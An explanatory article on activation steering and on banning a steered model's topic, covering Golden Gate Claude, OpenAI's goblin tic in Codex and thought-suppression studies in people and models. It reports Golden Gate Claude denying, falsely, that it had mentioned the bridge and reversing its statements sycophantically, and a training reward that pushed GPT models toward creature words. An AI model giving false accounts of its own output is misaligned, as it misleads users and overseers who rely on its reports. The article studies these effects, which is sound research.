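# Forbidding a steered language model to mention its topic: indirection, suppression, and what they show about goals

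## Steering, bans, and the ways of referring to a topic

Steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers inside it while it runs. Researchers find the pattern of numbers that corresponds to a subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthen it. The model then brings up the bridge even when answering unrelated questions. A user can also tell the steered model not to mention the bridge. The model may name the bridge anyway, drop the subject, or write about an orange landmark in San Francisco without naming it. The last kind of answer looks purposeful, but whether it is evidence of a purpose depends a good deal on how steering and bans work.

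### Tokens, activations and features

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The probability that a token with score z comes next is e^z divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. After "Once upon a", for example, the most likely next token is "time". To write a chatbot's reply, software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

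A language model turns text into scores through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, the model holds a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer reads and adds to. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, the list has 5,376 entries. A single entry rarely means anything by itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained in *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024) that a model spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts.

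A feature is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. The direction specifies how much to raise or lower each number in the activations to move the model's state toward a concept such as "Golden Gate Bridge". The idea that concepts lie along directions is a hypothesis, and according to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), it remains unclear precisely why steering along them works.

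To find features, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations x as a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, each f(x) is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalises poor reconstruction and large feature values, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct the activations at each token from a few active features, leaving the rest at zero. The concepts aren't specified in advance; people name each feature after training by reading the passages on which it is most active. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a given token, and the reconstruction explained at least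 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

### The steering operation

In its simplest form, steering adds a vector to the activations at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction of the chosen concept, and α is a number that sets the steering strength. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) uses this as the standard definition. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so removing the vector restores the original model.

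The direction v can come from a sparse autoencoder or from a simple subtraction. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) records a model's activations at the last token of the prompt "Tell me about X" and subtracts the average for 100 unrelated common nouns. The remainder is roughly what is specific to X. Other researchers use pairs of prompts, one that expresses the concept and one that doesn't, and average the differences in activations.

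Anthropic used a variant, which fixes a feature at a set value instead of adding to it. Templeton and colleagues split the activations into the part that the autoencoder could reconstruct and the leftover error. They replaced the value of one feature in the reconstruction with a number c, put the error back unchanged, and let the later layers carry on from there. They did this at every token position. A line of algebra shows how the two methods relate. If f(h) is the feature's natural value and d its direction, fixing it at c gives

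h′ = h + (c − f(h))d

so the size of the push depends on what the feature was already doing. When the feature is silent, the two methods coincide. They come apart when something else in the model acts on the feature. Suppose that a prompt forbids the bridge and that the earlier layers turn the bridge feature down in response. Adding αv leaves that reduction in place, while fixing the feature at c wipes it out. Whatever a ban achieves against a fixed feature, it has to achieve through other features, through the unexplained remainder, or in later layers.

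Researchers haven't settled which method steers better. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) steered Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B toward the Eiffel Tower. Holding the feature at a fixed value produced more references to the tower, with no loss of fluency. Earlier results from *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, favored the other method for Google's Gemma models.

The effects of steering are sensitive to its strength. When Louapre asked the model who it was, a coefficient of 8 was enough to make it describe itself as a large metal structure, and 11 reduced it to repetitive gibberish. When he asked for business ideas, the model showed no obvious effect at 8 and mentioned the tower clearly at 11. The best strengths fell in a narrow range around half the typical size of the layer's activations. Templeton and colleagues measured strength in multiples of the highest value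 a feature had reached on ordinary text, and mostly worked between −10 and 10. At around 100, the model tended to repeat a single token endlessly. It is unsurprising that a ban fails at such a setting, since every other instruction fails there too. The more interesting cases occur at lower strengths, where the topic intrudes but the model can still follow a user's requests.

### Golden Gate Claude

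The best-known steered model came out of the same work. Among the 34 million features, Templeton and colleagues found one whose strongest activations were essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had seen only text. According to Anthropic's information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding*, the feature also became active when users didn't name the bridge but asked about red suspension bridges or famous bridges in San Francisco.

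At lower activations, the feature was less specific. Templeton and colleagues saw weak activity on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, goes further, arguing that the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active, and that a name based on the strongest examples is falsely reassuring. This criticism has some force for steering, because researchers amplify a direction, and their label "Golden Gate Bridge" describes its strongest activations.

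When Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest natural value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Asked about its physical form, it said it was "the iconic bridge itself", whereas before it had replied that it was an AI and had no physical form.

Two days after the paper, on 23 May 2024, Anthropic opened a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet to the public for 24 hours. It gave no figure for the steering strength, so the factor of ten used in the paper's experiment may not apply to the demo. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), describes typical responses. Asked how to spend ten dollars, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison recorded two more examples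 in a blog post that week, also titled *Golden Gate Claude*. Asked for pelican names, the model first suggested "Golden Gate". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included wiping away any fog and pouring the chocolate over the "bridge/brick combination".

Anthropic stressed that it had neither trained Golden Gate Claude further nor added a system prompt, the hidden text a company uses to instruct its chatbot. Some users told the model to stop talking about the bridge, and its replies became famous. Their written ban didn't contradict any earlier instruction, because the steering acted directly on the model's activations rather than through text.

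### Instructions and decoding blocks

A ban in a prompt affects the model as other input does. The tokens of "Do not mention the Golden Gate Bridge" change the activations, which change the scores. The scores for the forbidden name usually fall, but they may not fall far enough, and the ban also puts the name into the text. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes the result as a contest between two pressures, one toward the word that the context calls for and one away from it, and reports that naming the forbidden word sometimes raises its probability.

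A decoding block changes the model's scores for possible next tokens before one is drawn. OpenAI lets programmers add a number between −100 and 100 to any token's score. Adding −100 multiplies the token's odds by e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which amounts to a ban. In an old example from OpenAI's help pages, blocking "time" turned "Once upon a" into "Once upon a midnight dreary", the opening of Poe's *The Raven*. The model did not have to understand or obey an instruction, because the block removed the most likely token and left only the others to draw from.

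The block can also fail, because it applies to tokens and the same word can be made of different tokens. OpenAI warns that a blocked word can still appear with different capitalisation or as a sequence of smaller tokens. When the block does keep the word out, similar words become more likely. With "pot" blocked, for example, a soup recipe may call for a "saucepan".

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of ban by having models play Taboo in Italian. In this party game, a player describes a word without using five obvious related words. With no ban, the small model Gemma 3 4B produced a valid description for 34.0% of the cards. An instruction in the prompt raised that to 91.2%, and a decoding block that also covered words with the same stem raised it to 98.5%. Nearly all of the block's remaining failures were descriptions that contained the answer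 itself, which was not on the blocked list. Steering the model away from the forbidden concepts, with no ban in the prompt, produced valid descriptions for only about 56% of the cards.

### Word bans and topic bans

These figures concern words, but a person who asks a chatbot to leave out the Golden Gate Bridge may want something broader. A word ban forbids certain words, while a topic ban forbids mentioning or alluding to a subject in any words. A chatbot that writes "the orange bridge" follows a word ban on "Golden Gate Bridge" but breaks a topic ban on the bridge.

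Decoding blocks can enforce a ban on words but not on a topic. No list of tokens corresponds to a topic, since words like "orange", "bridge" and "San Francisco" are also used for other subjects, and a list long enough to block every description of the bridge would block much of the language. A topic ban therefore has to be given as an instruction, which is less exact. Ordinary requests are also often ambiguous about which ban they set. "Don't mention the Golden Gate Bridge" can forbid either the words or the topic, and a model that answers with "the orange bridge" may have followed the narrower reading. Whether that answer is an evasion depends on which ban the prompt set.

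Indirect reference is text that points to the topic without naming it, and it can be more or less direct. The list below runs from most to least direct, starting with the name itself and ending with text that only shares the topic's setting.

| Way of referring | Example |
|---|---|
| Name | "the Golden Gate Bridge" |
| Inflected form | "the Golden Gate Bridge's towers" |
| Synonym | "Jinmen Daqiao", the bridge's name in Chinese |
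| Unique description | "the suspension bridge between San Francisco and Marin County" |
| Euphemism | "a certain crossing that had better stay nameless" |
| Analogy | "what the Eiffel Tower is to Paris, this is to San Francisco" |
| Allusion | "she stood by the water like Kim Novak in *Vertigo*, just before the plunge" |
| Association | "fog was coming in over the bay" |

A name or an inflected form counts as a mention, and a carefully worded ban on a word covers both. A topic ban also covers less direct references, including allusions. It doesn't cover mere associations, such as fog over a bay, which is related to the bridge but doesn't refer to it.

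The borders between these ways of referring to a topic depend on the reader. "The orange bridge" could also describe a suspension bridge in Lisbon of much the same colour, but after a conversation about San Francisco nobody would think of Lisbon. The allusion to *Vertigo* works only on someone who remembers that Novak's character jumps into the bay beneath the bridge. A practical test is to show the output alone to a person or another model that has seen neither the prompt nor the steering, and ask what the text is about. Candussio and colleagues scored their Taboo descriptions this way. Counting words is easier but misses a lot. Louapre counted the string "eiffel" in his model's answers and found that the count had a correlation of only 0.45 with another model's judgement of whether the tower was present. Some of the gap came from misspellings, and some from the model referring to the tower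 without naming it.

His model was under no ban, and neither was Golden Gate Claude when it wrote about fog and a bridge in a pretzel recipe. Steered models produce the kinds of reference in the lower rows of the table even without a ban, so it is risky to conclude from a single indirect answer under a ban that the ban caused it. The comparison also needs an unsteered model, because a model banned from saying "pot" will write "saucepan" without any steering. Below, "circumvention" means indirect reference beyond what the unsteered model produces under the same ban, whatever the cause.

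A steered model that is forbidden to mention its topic might name it anyway, stop referring to it in any form, or refer to it in one of the ways further down the table. The first question is which of these happens. If the topic does come back, the second question is whether the model has a goal, meaning something in it that would find another way to refer to the topic whenever one was blocked, or whether steering has only made every form of the topic more likely.

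## Two public cases: Golden Gate Claude and the goblin ban in Codex

Golden Gate Claude was online for only a day, and at least one user spent part of it trying to make the model avoid the bridge. On 24 May 2024, riceissa (2024) posted the whole conversation on GitHub as *golden gate claude, round 1*. It seems to be the only complete conversation still public in which a user forbade the demo to mention the bridge. The other well-known case came two years later, when OpenAI told its coding assistant Codex to stop talking about goblins, a habit the underlying model had picked up in training.

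### A game with Golden Gate Claude

Before any ban, the model welcomed the user to the Golden Gate Bridge and described the view and the fog. When asked who it was, it said it was an AI made by Anthropic and "particularly fascinated" by the bridge. It used the bridge's full name eight times in its first four replies. After asking two questions about this habit, riceissa proposed a game in which the model could not mention San Francisco or the Golden Gate Bridge for its next ten replies.

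The model broke the rule while accepting it, by promising not to mention "the iconic San Francisco bridge", a phrase that names the city and clearly identifies the bridge. The model also suggested playing with other landmarks instead. The user insisted on San Francisco and the bridge, and the model accepted again, this time naming the city twice.

The next question was an ordinary one about how the model was doing that day. Its answer is the only one under the ban that contains neither forbidden name. The model wrote that low-hanging fog had worried it that morning, but that the sky had cleared and marine winds were blowing through "the bay area". Fog and sea wind are only associations, but "the bay area" is more revealing because people use it as a name for the region around San Francisco. Someone who read only this reply would probably guess the city but might not guess the bridge.

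The user next asked the model who it was. It gave its name and its maker and claimed that it could digitally recreate San Francisco's landmarks. It added that it would try to say this "without mentioning the massive bridge this time". After a sentence about San Francisco landmarks, that phrase clearly identifies the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model had already lost the game by naming the city. The user declared the round over. The model conceded, using the bridge's full name for the first time since the ban. It announced in a single sentence that it would stop trying to avoid the subject and that it would be more obedient.

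In a second round, the model began by promising to be extra careful about both names, but it used both in the promise. When the user asked where the model was located, it replied that it couldn't say because that would involve discussing "the iconic bridge". It then mentioned a bright orange color and churning fog, which it called hints.

This passage looks the most like deliberate allusion, but the model said it was hinting that it was *not* near San Francisco. The denial could be playful, a way of inviting the user to guess. However, it contains the forbidden name, so the hints had nothing left to convey. It is at least as easy to read the reply as a muddle of bridge-related phrases and half-followed rules.

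The user then tightened the ban so that the model could not name San Francisco even to deny being there. The model agreed to write only about the scenery. Asked again where it was, it described the Pacific coastline, salty mist and cargo ships, but in the third sentence it placed "the iconic Golden Gate Bridge" to the west. When the user pointed this out, the model wrote that it could not resist the bridge, and gave up.

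The model wrote eleven replies from its first acceptance of the rule to the end, and ten of them name the city or the bridge. By the user's rule, the ban mostly failed. The model restated the rule correctly several times, so it evidently understood it, but that did little to make it comply.

Some of those ten breaches are weaker evidence than others, because it is hard to discuss a ban without repeating its terms. An ordinary chatbot might also reply, "I won't mention San Francisco." Only four of the eleven replies answer a question about something other than the game, and only the last of these gives the bridge's full name. The first alludes to the bridge through fog and wind, the second mentions "the massive bridge", and the third describes the color and weather of "the iconic bridge". The references get more direct each time, which could suggest growing pressure to mention the bridge,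 but four replies are too few to establish a trend, and the user changed the rules between them.

The model used these phrases without the ban too. It had written "the iconic bridge" twice before the game began, and its first reply mentioned the fog and the bay. Orange appeared in replies to other users. When Willison asked the demo for pelican names, with no ban in place, it justified "Golden Gate" by the pelican's "striking orange color". "The iconic bridge" was therefore part of the steered model's usual vocabulary, rather than a euphemism it devised to get around the rule. The ban may only have removed the full name from a few replies and left the rest of that vocabulary in place.

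### The model's statements about itself

The transcript also contains several of the model's claims about its own behavior, and most of them are false. Before the game, riceissa asked why it was obsessed with the bridge, and it denied any fixation in a reply that named the bridge twice. When asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, it denied doing so and called the impression "an illusion". It also claimed that its first reply had not mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, though that reply began by welcoming the user to the bridge. In the second round, it wrote that it was nowhere near San Francisco and then immediately claimed that it had not yet mentioned San Francisco in that round.

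These claims are about text in the model's input. If even these are wrong, the model's claims about the causes of its behavior deserve little trust, because those causes aren't in the conversation.

In this case we know the main cause of the model's repeated returns to the bridge, because Anthropic's researchers had amplified a feature. The model's own explanation was that it had decided to be whimsical and pretend to be in San Francisco. A person might well have such a reason, but the model's explanation leaves out the amplified feature.

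The model's statements also varied with the form of the user's messages. Three times riceissa asked *why* the model was obsessed with the bridge or kept mentioning the bridge or the city, and each time it rejected the premise. When riceissa instead stated that it had broken the rule, also three times, it always agreed, and twice it added that it could not resist. Anyone who treats "cannot resist" as evidence of an urge needs a reason to give less weight to "I'm not actually obsessed" as evidence against one. A simpler explanation is that an apology is a likely continuation after an accusation. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, a review of chatbots' linguistic habits, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) count reversals under pressure without new evidence among the signs of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. Here the user was right, so the reversals made the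 model's statements more accurate, but sycophancy could still have produced them.

The model's denials and confessions in this conversation are both weak evidence about whether it had a goal. A steered model may still be able to report its own state correctly under better conditions.

### One conversation, played as a game

Nobody has published the same conversation with the ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet, so we can't tell exactly which breaches the steering caused. Some are easy to attribute to it, such as the claim to be on the Pacific coast with a view of the bridge, which an unsteered model would hardly make. But an unsteered model might repeat the city's name while accepting the rule, and it might joke about a certain landmark because riceissa had presented the ban as a game.

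There are also no repeated samples, although the same steered model can answer the same question differently. A user in the chat channel of Pantsbuild, a programming tool, was surprised at how much the demo's replies varied between tries. In one reply the model quickly switched to the bridge, and in another it stayed with the user's subject for longer. An earlier reply didn't mention the bridge, though the user may not yet have turned on the steered version. A second attempt at riceissa's game could therefore have gone better or worse for the model.

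The conversation also made the ban hard to follow. The bridge's full name had already appeared ten times before the ban, eight times from the model and twice from the user, and language models readily repeat names in their input. Two of the four ordinary questions asked where the model was, which comes close to asking a model steered toward a landmark to name it. When the model proposed other landmarks, a change of subject that might have helped it, the user declined. A request for a soup recipe in a fresh conversation would have been a fairer test of whether the model could avoid mentioning the bridge.

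### Goblins in OpenAI's models

Unlike the bridge transcript, the goblin case includes measurements. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI searched its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These percentages don't show how common the words were before the launch, and OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

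The creatures appeared mainly in metaphors. Futurism's *Creature Feature* reports that one user saw the model describe software bugs as goblins and gremlins, and that another received a message about a bug fix containing the phrase "goblin with a flashlight".

With GPT-5.4 the goblins multiplied again, and this time OpenAI traced most of them to a single setting. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called Nerdy came with a system prompt that asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of their mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives

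(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

so goblins were about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT. A third of the mentions still came from conversations in which nobody had chosen that personality.

The playful prompt explained part of this. To explain the rest, OpenAI looked at reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a scoring system rewards some of the model's answers and the model becomes more likely to write similar ones. OpenAI compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward intended to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

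That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from answers given with the prompt to answers given without it, and described a loop that could have strengthened it. In that loop, the reward favored playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins. The model then mentioned goblins more often, and some of its answers became examples for the next round of training by imitation. GPT-5.5's training examples included many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons suspiciously often. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

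OpenAI presents strong evidence that the Nerdy reward favored creatures. Its evidence for the spread is more circumstantial, because some other part of training could have caused the parallel rise in both conditions. A more direct test would have been to retrain the model without the reward and compare the two versions, but OpenAI reports no such comparison.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. It also removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. Although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had.

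GPT-5.5's goblin habit is in its weights and does not come from steering like Anthropic's, so there is no added vector to remove. The habit is also more a matter of style than of subject. GPT-5.5 used goblins to talk about whatever it was already discussing, while Golden Gate Claude kept turning the conversation to the bridge. A ban creates a similar conflict in both cases, because something had made one kind of content much more likely and someone then tried to hold it back with a written instruction. Fixing a feature resets the relevant activations while the model runs. Nothing does this in GPT-5.5, so an instruction may work better against goblins.

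### The ban in Codex

When OpenAI's employees began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, they noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added a line to the standing instructions that Codex sends to the model with the user's request. The line, which Willison (2026) quoted on 28 April, bans talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and "other animals or creatures" unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* pointed out that the line appears twice in the instructions and interpreted the repetition as emphasis. According to an Ars Technica report quoted on Slashdot, the instructions for earlier models in the same file do not include it.

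The six named creatures are the tic words that OpenAI found in its investigation. If the instruction had named only those, it would have been an ordinary word ban, and the model could have complied by writing about imps and gnomes. The phrase about other animals and creatures rules out those substitutes and brings the instruction closer to a topic ban. On its own, the phrase would also rule out a lot of harmless text, such as the animal names a programmer needs for a zoo's website, which is presumably why OpenAI made an exception for relevance.

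The ban still allows playful metaphors without creatures. GPT-5.5 could compare a bug to a haunted light switch or a sock lost in the laundry. Whether it makes such replacements depends partly on what it learned in training. If it learned to favor whimsical comparisons in general, it should still use other kinds under the ban, but if it learned to favor creature words in particular, its prose should mostly become plainer. OpenAI's comparison of answers with and without goblins can't show which it learned, because answers with goblins may also be more whimsical in other ways.

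There seems to be no published count of how often Codex mentioned creatures, or used substitutes for them, under the ban. OpenAI gives no figures for Codex with the instruction in place, and neither do the press stories. Gizmodo describes chat logs posted by Barron Roth, a Google employee, in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 used "goblin" several times in one day, roughly as a person might say "thingy". Roth's agents ran in OpenClaw, a different program that may not have included Codex's instructions. The "goblin with a flashlight" did come from Codex, but it is unclear whether the ban was active then.

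Later anecdotes are even weaker evidence, because people who look for goblins will find more of them. After the line became public, users began joking about a "Goblin Mode", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a mock prompt asking for GPT-6 with "extra goblins".

A proper measurement would be fairly easy to make, because OpenAI published a command that starts Codex with every line containing "goblins" deleted from the instructions. Anyone with access to GPT-5.5 could run the same tasks with and without the ban and compare the results. Wu and colleagues propose two measures that fit the purpose. The first is the share of responses in which a pattern occurs. The second counts only the responses in which a judge also finds the pattern out of place:

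U = (responses in which the pattern occurs and is unwarranted) / (all eligible responses)

The second measure suits the Codex ban better, because the instruction permits mentions of relevant animals. Counting only "goblin" would miss a switch to imps, so the patterns should include other creatures and, separately, other whimsical comparisons.

Possible substitutes for goblins would need the same care as fog in the bridge case. Raccoons and pigeons were already tic words before the ban, so a few mentions under it would not mean that the model was using them to replace goblins. Only an increase over runs without the ban would point to replacement. As in the bridge case, the comparison also needs a model without the habit, given the same instruction.

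As of 1 October 2026, Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest models from eight developers. They also caution that a list of banned words can change a model's wording without changing its judgements. A change of wording would have been enough for OpenAI, because people had complained about the wording. The company's account stops at GPT-5.5, and it is unclear whether later models in Codex still have the ban. If filtering the training data and correcting the reward worked, the ban should be less necessary for those models.

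## What a ban does to a model that has not been steered

Neither Golden Gate Claude nor Codex was compared with an ordinary model under the same ban, though both cases needed that comparison. Other researchers have put bans on ordinary models, mostly to find out whether telling a model to avoid something makes the model more likely to write it. The idea comes from psychology, where people who tried not to think of a white bear kept thinking of it. For both people and models, the answer depends on whether researchers compare the ban with no instruction, an instruction to do the opposite, or a ban on something else.

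### The white bear experiment

In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues had 34 students speak their thoughts into a tape recorder for five minutes at a time. Half first tried not to think of a white bear, then tried to think of one. The other half did the tasks in reverse order. Everyone rang a bell whenever the bear came to mind, and the researchers counted bell rings and spoken mentions.

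Students who began by suppressing the thought reported it 6.3 times on average in those five minutes, and 22.1 times in the next five, when they were free to think of it. Students who began by thinking of the bear reported it 16.4 times, then 7.3 times while suppressing it. Suppression therefore cut the thoughts by more than half without stopping them. Paradoxically, students who had suppressed the bear then thought of it about a third more often, once they were free to, than students who began by thinking of it.

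Wegner later proposed ironic process theory to explain such results. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, describe its two processes. One is a deliberate, tiring search for something else to think about. The other is an automatic, nearly effortless check for the unwanted thought. When a person is rushed or has to keep a string of digits in mind, the search falters but the check continues and brings the thought back.

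Wang and colleagues pooled 31 studies and expressed the effects in standard deviations. People suppressing a thought with nothing else to do had it much less than people trying to have it (−1.38). Under mental strain, they had it somewhat more (+0.34). The later rebound was small (0.19) and could not be distinguished from zero after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Purdon (2020), in *Thought Suppression*, calls the field's results highly inconsistent and heavily influenced by experimental artifact.

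The figure of +0.34 compares people suppressing a thought with people trying to think of it. Wang and colleagues left out comparisons with people who could think about anything they liked. Strain makes it harder to concentrate on a thought as well as to suppress it, so the suppressors can think of it more than the control group partly because the control group is struggling to concentrate. The figure therefore doesn't show that suppressors thought of the bear more than they would have if nobody had mentioned it.

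Nothing in the design of a language model corresponds to a tiring search and an effortless check. If a ban backfires in a model, a simpler explanation to try first is that the model copied the forbidden word from the ban.

### How often the banned word appears

The most detailed measurements come from *Semantic Gravity Wells*, in which the independent researcher Shailesh Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from China. Rana's central quantity is semantic pressure, the probability that the model answers with a certain word when nothing forbids it:

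P₀ = Σ P(v | prompt) × P(the word ends here | prompt, v)

The sum runs over the spellings v of the word, such as "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS". The second factor keeps "Parisian" from counting as "Paris". Because P₀ comes from a prompt without the ban, it measures the model's existing tendency to use the word, which the ban has to overcome.

Rana collected 2,500 questions with one natural answer each. Some were facts ("The capital of France is ___"), some were idioms ("Spill the ___"), and others were surreal sentences with a missing word. The model had to answer in exactly one English word, either with no further rule or with the added line "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer." Sixteen sampled answers per question gave 40,000 answers under the ban. The more likely a word was to begin with, the more often it appeared anyway:

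| Probability of the word without the ban | Answers that contained it under the ban |
|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 or more | 43.9% |

Rana summarised the trend with a logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

p(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 P₀))

The curve gives a 5% chance that the model uses the banned word when the word had no chance of appearing without the ban, 17% when it had an even chance, and 45% when it was certain to appear. The curve fits the averages well, but individual questions scatter widely around it.

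Without the ban, these words would have appeared at least four times in five, so a failure rate of 44% is an improvement. To check whether the ban ever backfired, Rana compared P₀ with P₁, the word's probability under the ban. A question counted as a failure if the banned word appeared in the model's answer when it always picked the most likely token. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the 624 failures (about 170) and 13% of the 1,876 successes (about 240). It therefore made the word more likely in roughly one question out of six, and in most of those the model still avoided it. Some of these increases may be numerical error, since the model's arithmetic was imprecise enough to shift a typical probability by 0.003.

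Averaged over failures and successes in Rana's figures, the ban lowered the probability of words that had started at 0.8 or more by about 0.56. For words that had started below 0.2, the average change was close to zero. Banning these unlikely words usually had almost no effect, but it occasionally led the model to say them. In 942 of the 1,004 questions with such words, the ban held and had lowered the probability by an average of 0.02. In the other 62, the model said the banned word, and the ban had raised its probability by an average of 0.41.

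Rana also looked for the layer where successes and failures begin to differ. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, and one can convert the activations after each layer into word probabilities as if the model ended there. The banned word had almost no probability in any condition up to layer 21, but its probability rose steeply between layers 22 and 27. For words with high pressure, its final probability was 0.86 in the failures and 0.22 in the successes, although the two groups were almost identical without the ban (0.94 and 0.93).

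Each layer consists of attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each position separately. In the last layer, attention lowered the banned word's score slightly and the feed-forward network raised it a lot. In the failures, the feed-forward network raised the score more (12.4 against 9.7) and attention lowered it less (0.8 against 1.2).

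To check that these late layers matter, Rana copied activations from a run without the ban into the run with it, one layer at a time. This changed nothing up to layer 17. In the last layers, it raised the word's probability by as much as 0.38 where the ban had worked, because it undid the ban's effect. Where the ban had failed, the same swap lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so in those cases the ban had made the late activations favor the word more. However, the test used equal numbers of questions from each level of pressure, which gives extra weight to the rare failures on unlikely words.

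Paying more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" doesn't explain why the ban failed, because the model did this in 90% of the failures and 93% of the successes. The figure for successes comes from the corrected version of the paper. The first version didn't check how common the pattern was when the ban worked.

These results all come from one model giving one-word answers. The violation rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary writing, because the forbidden word is the answer to every question, whereas a chatbot that must avoid mentioning a bridge can usually write about something else. The count also leaves out indirect references such as "the French capital".

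### What remains when the word is gone

The best evidence for longer texts comes from Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. They gave 136 requests, each in five versions, to Llama 3.1 8B. The requests covered 17 concepts, including white bears, knives, passwords and self-harm. They measured how often the model's text named the concept and how close it was to the concept in meaning.

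| Added to "Describe an arctic environment" | Texts naming the concept | Similarity to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| a request to include a white bear | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| a ban on mentioning a white bear | 0% | 0.284 |
| a ban on mentioning or alluding to a large white Arctic mammal | 0% | 0.282 |
| a ban on mentioning flowers | 12.3% | 0.299 |

The zeros may be partly due to the method. Ramnauth and Scassellati wanted to study cases in which the ban had worked, so they excluded texts that named the concept from their analyses of the bans. The figures for the direct ban cover 375 texts, while those for the other versions that did not ban the concept cover 408. If all 33 missing texts broke the ban, the model named the concept in 8% of cases, almost as often as with no ban.

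Texts written under the direct ban drifted toward the banned concept even when they never named it, which the authors call semantic leakage. When texts were matched by request, those written under the ban scored 0.012 higher in similarity to the concept than those written with no added instruction, a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, the text written under the ban would be closer to the concept in about 59 out of 100 pairs and farther from it in the other 41. Asking the model to include the concept had ten times the effect.

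Telling the model not to mention *flowers* produced texts 0.0115 closer to the white bear than telling it not to mention white bears did. The ban on the concept therefore made the text slightly closer to it than no ban did, but slightly further from it than an unrelated ban did. Perhaps any extra rule changes how the model writes, for example by keeping it closer to the literal request, and the specific ban partly reverses that change.

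The exclusions make both comparisons harder to interpret, because the researchers removed texts that name the white bear only under the two bans on the concept. Such texts are presumably closer to the concept in meaning, so removing them everywhere would lower the scores for the other versions. That would enlarge the drift relative to no ban and shrink or even reverse the gap with the unrelated ban. The published numbers support a small drift but can't show that naming the concept in the ban caused it.

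An effect of this size would matter little to someone who only wants a chatbot to avoid a subject, but it matters more as a baseline for measuring circumvention. Suppose a steered model under a ban writes texts that are 0.02 closer to its topic than texts written with neither steering nor a ban. If the same ban moves an unsteered model's texts 0.012 closer to the topic, the ban alone can explain more than half of that difference.

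A mean shift of 0.012 could come from every text shifting imperceptibly, or from one text in ten shifting as much as it would if the model were asked to include the concept. In the second case, someone with a few transcripts could easily find one that seems to talk around the forbidden topic, even though nobody had steered the model. To tell the two cases apart, someone who doesn't know the topic could try to guess it from each text. Only in the second case would they regularly succeed on a small share of texts.

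Models drifted toward related subjects much more for some banned concepts than for others. When told not to mention self-harm, they often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. These subjects usually appear alongside self-harm in text, and safety training may have strengthened the connection, so writing about them need not be euphemism or an attempt to raise the topic indirectly. The baseline of indirect reference is high for such a topic, and a steered model would have to exceed it by a good margin.

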